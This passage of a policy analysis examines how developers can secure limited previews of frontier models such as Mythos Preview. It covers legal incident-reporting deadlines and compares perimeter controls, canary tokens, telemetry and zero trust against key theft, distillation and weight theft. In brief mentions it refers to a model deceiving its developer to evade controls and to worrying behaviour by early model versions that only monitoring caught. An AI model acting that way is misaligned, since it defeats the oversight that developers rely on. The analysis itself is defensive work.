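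| EU, AI Act | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| EU, GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |

The California deadlines come from the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee counts the 15 days from the incident itself, which would leave about one day to report a leak that went unnoticed for two weeks, but the statute's wording takes precedence. The New York deadline is in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. According to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the deadline runs from when the developer determines that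 an incident has occurred. That gives a developer some reason to delay the determination, so an internal time limit for making it would be sensible.

Most key thefts would probably not have to be reported under either state law. California's definition of a reportable incident covers unauthorised access to weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises such a risk. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview to build websites caused none of these incidents. A thief who used the model to shut down a hospital network might well cause a reportable incident, but the report would come too late to prevent the harm.

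An incident report in New York must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The public will also be able to report incidents through an office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Public reports could matter, since Anthropic learned of its vendor incident from an outside tip.

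The EU has more detailed deadlines in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories have two days to send a first report if a model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as stolen weights. They have ten days after a death and fifteen after other serious harm. It is arguable whether two weeks of unauthorised use counts as a serious breach. In a preview, the GDPR may apply sooner than any AI law, because partners' prompts and logs often contain personal data.

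US federal pressure has so far relied on voluntary promises. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force told laboratories in October to report rogue behaviour by their models. On 3 December the White House published dates agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

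The controls are meant to keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That phrase describes a model acting on its own more than a thief using a partner's key. An auditor could examine both by running an unannounced drill and timing the response. But the agreement sets no date by which auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

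## Perimeter control, canaries and telemetry compared on the same attacks

A developer with limited money and staff can't build every control at once. Comparing the controls on the same five threats shows what each would leave uncovered.

### Five threats and four controls

In this table, a control prevents a threat if it normally stops the attacker from getting in, detects it if it can raise an alarm, limits it if it makes the attack harder or reduces the damage, and misses it if it makes little difference.

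| Threat | Perimeter | Separation | Canary tokens | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider using someone else's login | Prevents, if the login's owner lacks permission for the model | Limits | Detects, if the outsider explores | Detects |
| Stolen partner key | Limits | Limits | Detects, if the thief tries a decoy | Detects |
| Approved user outside the approved purpose | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects |
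| Many accounts collecting outputs for distillation | Limits | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| Theft of the weights | Limits | Limits | Detects, if there are decoys near the weights | Usually misses |

An outsider using an approved person's login can pass a permission check, so the login has to be hard for anyone else to use. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individual users of its most permissive cyber models to have a login that resists phishing, in which a fake page tricks someone into giving away their password. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems had this protection. API keys don't have it, so expiry dates and network restrictions can only limit what a thief does with a stolen key.

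Separation limits the damage from a stolen key to one partner's compartment, although the thief can still use the model.

An approved user working outside the approved purpose has the right key and device and no reason to touch a canary token. OpenAI tells customers in its Daybreak programme for cyber defenders to use only the organisation, workspace and API project named in their approval, and it includes work "in excess of granted authorization" in its definition of cyber abuse. A server can automatically check which project a request comes from, but telemetry is needed to detect that a tester has started working on a rival's software.

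An invitation list limits distillation but doesn't stop a dishonest partner. Telemetry can expose distillation even when each request looks harmless. In the campaigns Anthropic described in February, one typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It became suspicious only because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic.

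Someone who copies the weights from a server may never send the model a prompt, so the usage logs may contain no trace of the theft. Network logs could reveal a large transfer, but a careful intruder will avoid the machines that keep them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by the security firm Mandiant, describes spies who hide on routers and similar devices that lack standard monitoring. Some of these intrusions lasted nearly 400 days, so organisations that kept logs for 90 days couldn't find out how the intruders had got in. Kutscher doesn't report a theft of model weights, but the same approach would suit one.

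### Expected days of exposure

The security writer Winn Schwartau judges a defence by comparing three times. It works if

*P* > *D* + *R*,

where *P* is how long the protection holds, *D* is how long detection takes and *R* is how long the reaction takes. In Schwartau's example, robbers break the window of a jewellery shop. If the glass gives no protection, the alarm takes a second and the police take two minutes, the robbers have 121 seconds.

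A thief with a working stolen key can use the model immediately, until the developer notices and revokes the key. Stealing weights takes longer because they have to be copied. If the weights fill one terabyte and the network limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second, copying them takes about 22 hours. An alarm and a response within that time can stop the theft before it is complete.

For stolen access, a developer can compare improvements by multiplying the chance of a breach by the number of days until access ends. Assuming at most one breach, the expected days of exposure are:

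| Chance of a breach | Access ends after 14 days | Access ends after one day |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| 7% | 1.0 | 0.07 |

The two probabilities come from applying the earlier leak formula to 3,000 and 300 people over three months, with an assumed leak rate per person. The 14 days are roughly how long the vendors' contractors could access Mythos Preview. Kutscher also reports 14 days as the median time intruders went undetected in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 days the year before. One day is a target, and no developer appears to have published evidence of being able to meet it.

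Faster detection reduces exposure more than a smaller group does here, but only because of the chosen numbers. If better monitoring cut detection time to three days instead of one, the exposure would be 1.6 days, and reducing the group to 300 people would be the better choice.

Allowing only one breach also makes the large group look safer than it is. At the assumed rate, 3,000 people would cause an average of 0.75 breaches. If each lasted 14 days, total exposure would average 10.5 days instead of 7.4.

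More seriously, the calculation treats every day of access as equally harmful, although a thief may need only a few minutes to get a working exploit. Kutscher reports that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing the access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Suppose half the harm from a 14-day breach happens in the first hour and the rest is spread evenly. Ending access after one day then prevents about 47% of the harm, while using a smaller group to reduce the chance of a breach from 53% to 7% prevents about 87%. The smaller group prevents more harm whenever the first hour accounts for more than about 7% of the total.

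The calculation also treats all intruders alike, although a ransomware gang could do more damage in an afternoon than a hobbyist could in two weeks. The most capable intruders may stay much longer than 14 days. In Mandiant's espionage cases, the median stay was 122 days. With a 53% chance of a breach, that would give an expected exposure of 65 days.

### Zero trust

Zero trust, a term coined by John Kindervag at the research firm Forrester, is the best-known alternative to trusting whoever has already entered a network. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) set out its principles for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Zero Trust Architecture*. They compare a traditional network to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and then mix freely near the gates. Zero trust puts checks closer to each resource that needs protection, so that passing one gives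 as little access as possible.

A program called the policy engine decides whether to allow each request. It checks who is asking and from which device, and may also check the time, the location and the user's past behaviour. A request from the company's own network gets no special treatment. If the policy engine approves, another program opens the connection and can close it later if something changes. Permission to use one resource doesn't automatically extend to another.

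In the Mythos Preview case, zero trust would therefore have helped mainly by requiring a permission check for each model, before anyone had to detect anything.

The checks can be less strict than the name suggests. Rose and colleagues call for a decision on each request, but accept that the system may have verified the user only "sometime recently". An attacker with an employee's valid login and laptop may still reach whatever that employee can. Rose and colleagues think a system that considers past behaviour is more likely to notice such an attacker than a traditional perimeter is, but they don't measure how often it would.

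The approach also creates a new point of failure. If the policy engine goes down, nobody can work, and an attacker who takes it over can approve requests that should be refused. NIST later worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems from commercially available technology. These examples are good evidence that companies can build zero trust systems, but they don't show how many intrusions those systems prevent.

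Zero trust suits a limited release better than a public one. Rose and colleagues apply their principles to work within an organisation or with its partners, but not to anonymous members of the public, because a company can't impose its internal rules on them. In a limited release, a developer can require fifty partners to register their devices and networks.

Perimeter control and monitoring therefore partly overlap. Telemetry depends on reliable identities. If forty engineers at a bank share one key, the log can link a strange request to the bank but not to a particular engineer. Canary tokens need a boundary too, because a decoy key is informative only in a place few people are allowed to enter.

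The perimeter also depends on telemetry. A server can refuse a login from an unfamiliar country only if it has a record of where the user normally works. Rose and colleagues note that most definitions of zero trust still refer to perimeters in some way, and they expect most organisations to combine the two approaches indefinitely. The approaches differ mainly in whether the developer keeps checking users after letting them in. The developer must still choose which to work on first, because a security engineer who is tightening logins can't also be investigating alerts.

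### The case for a tighter perimeter first

A perimeter can stop an attack before the attacker gets anything, which matters most when much of the damage happens in the first hour. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender who chooses how much to spend on finding weaknesses before an attack and on repairs afterwards. In its numerical examples, faster repair could shorten a compromise without making it less likely. Faster repair is therefore little help if one exploit is enough to shut down a hospital.

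*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) goes further by concluding that a defender with a fixed budget should spend all of it on prevention once attackers are capable enough. In its model, any spending on detection beyond that point increases the total risk. This result depends on an assumption that detection can make extreme losses more likely. That may fit some attacks on connected financial systems, but there is little reason to expect it when a developer checks whether a partner's key has leaked.

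Giving fewer people access also leaves fewer logins to steal and fewer alerts to investigate. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Lindner, the security chief who called the Mythos leak inevitable, still concluded that companies need to limit who can reach their most vital systems.

Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an article on Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that third parties were involved in nearly half of all breaches, up 60% in a year. Only 23% of third-party organisations had fully fixed the gaps in their multifactor authentication. For weak passwords and wrong permissions, fixing half the problems took almost eight months. A developer that waits for its vendors to improve could wait longer than the preview lasts, but it can cut off unnecessary access itself in an afternoon. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity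 centre, also treats vendor portals and preview environments as part of the risk of sharing frontier models.

A tighter perimeter also requires less surveillance of customers than detection does. The developer needs to know who the users are and which devices they have, but it doesn't need to read their source code. Detection requires logs, and Rose and colleagues warn that the logs can become a target. Requiring logs can also exclude honest users. In April, OpenAI warned that customers who wanted zero data retention might face limits on its more permissive cyber models, so a hospital that can't let OpenAI store its data might get less help finding security flaws in its systems.

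*Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. That combination weakens this objection, but some customers may object even to software reading their prompts.

### The case for detection first

A large group is likely to leak, and a developer can't be sure that it has closed every way in. Majumdar and Chavan give a formula for how long testing and repair must continue before a system is probably safe from a fixed set of attacks. With *N* attacks, a chance of at least *ε* of finding each unresolved one in a round of testing, and an acceptable failure probability *δ*, the developer needs at most about

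ln(*N*/*δ*) / *ε*

rounds. Suppose a preview has 100 unknown ways in and a week of testing has a 10% chance of finding each one. The formula guarantees a 95% chance of closing them all only after about 76 weeks. It also assumes that every repair works and lasts and that no new way in appears. Few previews run that long without changes, so the developer should expect some intruders to get in and prepare to find them.

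Even a perfect perimeter would not stop an approved user from misusing the model. If approved users caused 40% of the expected harm, stopping every outsider would leave that 40% untouched, while telemetry could reduce the harm from both groups. This is the best reason to spend on detection early, because extra vetting cannot replace it.

A developer can also use detection to find weak points in its perimeter. Anthropic found that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its routes for education, security research and startups, and it strengthened verification there. A company that hadn't detected the campaigns might have spent the same money checking legitimate customers.

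A company without good monitoring depends on outsiders to tell it about an intrusion, and a spy who steals an exploit has no reason to do so. Kutscher reports that organisations first detected malicious activity themselves in 52% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 43% the year before. In the rest, they presumably learned of it from outsiders, as Anthropic did with its vendor incident.

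Some problems come from the model rather than its users. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, point out that Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour of early Mythos versions only during monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review had ended. They want less reliance on pre-release testing and more on staged deployment, live telemetry and repeated authorisation. But they were comparing monitoring with tests, so their argument doesn't establish that telemetry should come before better access control.

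### Which to build first

Some perimeter improvements take so little work that they should come first. The developer can check every account's permission for each model, require phishing-resistant logins, and remove unneeded vendor access, all without excluding legitimate users. The developer can add a small set of canary tokens at the same time, since this also takes little work.

After that, telemetry is probably the better investment. Tightening the perimeter further means excluding useful people, and even a very small group can include someone who misuses the model. A separate environment can wait if the preview is short, but it is worth funding earlier if the programme will last for months or the developer is mainly worried about theft of the weights.

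*Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) offers some support for combining the two. In its model, a defender splits a budget between preventing break-ins and cleaning up afterwards. The defender's loss depends on the chance that an attacker has taken over a machine, multiplied by the time needed to recover it, much like the exposure calculation above. In the model, a defender with more accurate detectors should spend a larger share on prevention. With accurate alarms, the defender can clean up the right machines and have more money left for keeping attackers out.

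Detectors also helped most in their model when attacks had a low chance of success, which fits the idea of closing the easy routes first. But the model takes detector accuracy as given and omits the cost of improving it, so it can't determine how much a developer should spend on telemetry.

The order should change if the facts differ from these assumptions. If a single answer from the model could cause a disaster, too much of the harm would come in the first hour for detection to help, so the developer should start with a very small group. It should also start with a very small group if unannounced drills show that its staff still take a week to notice a stolen key. If most misuse comes from approved users, telemetry becomes more urgent, and a developer whose partners won't accept it should reconsider whether to give them the model.

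The harm from excluding people matters just as much. Reducing a preview from 3,000 people to 300 lowers the chance of a leak, but it also stops the other 2,700 from using the model to repair software. If one of them would have found a serious flaw in a hospital system before an attacker did, the smaller preview could leave the public less safe.
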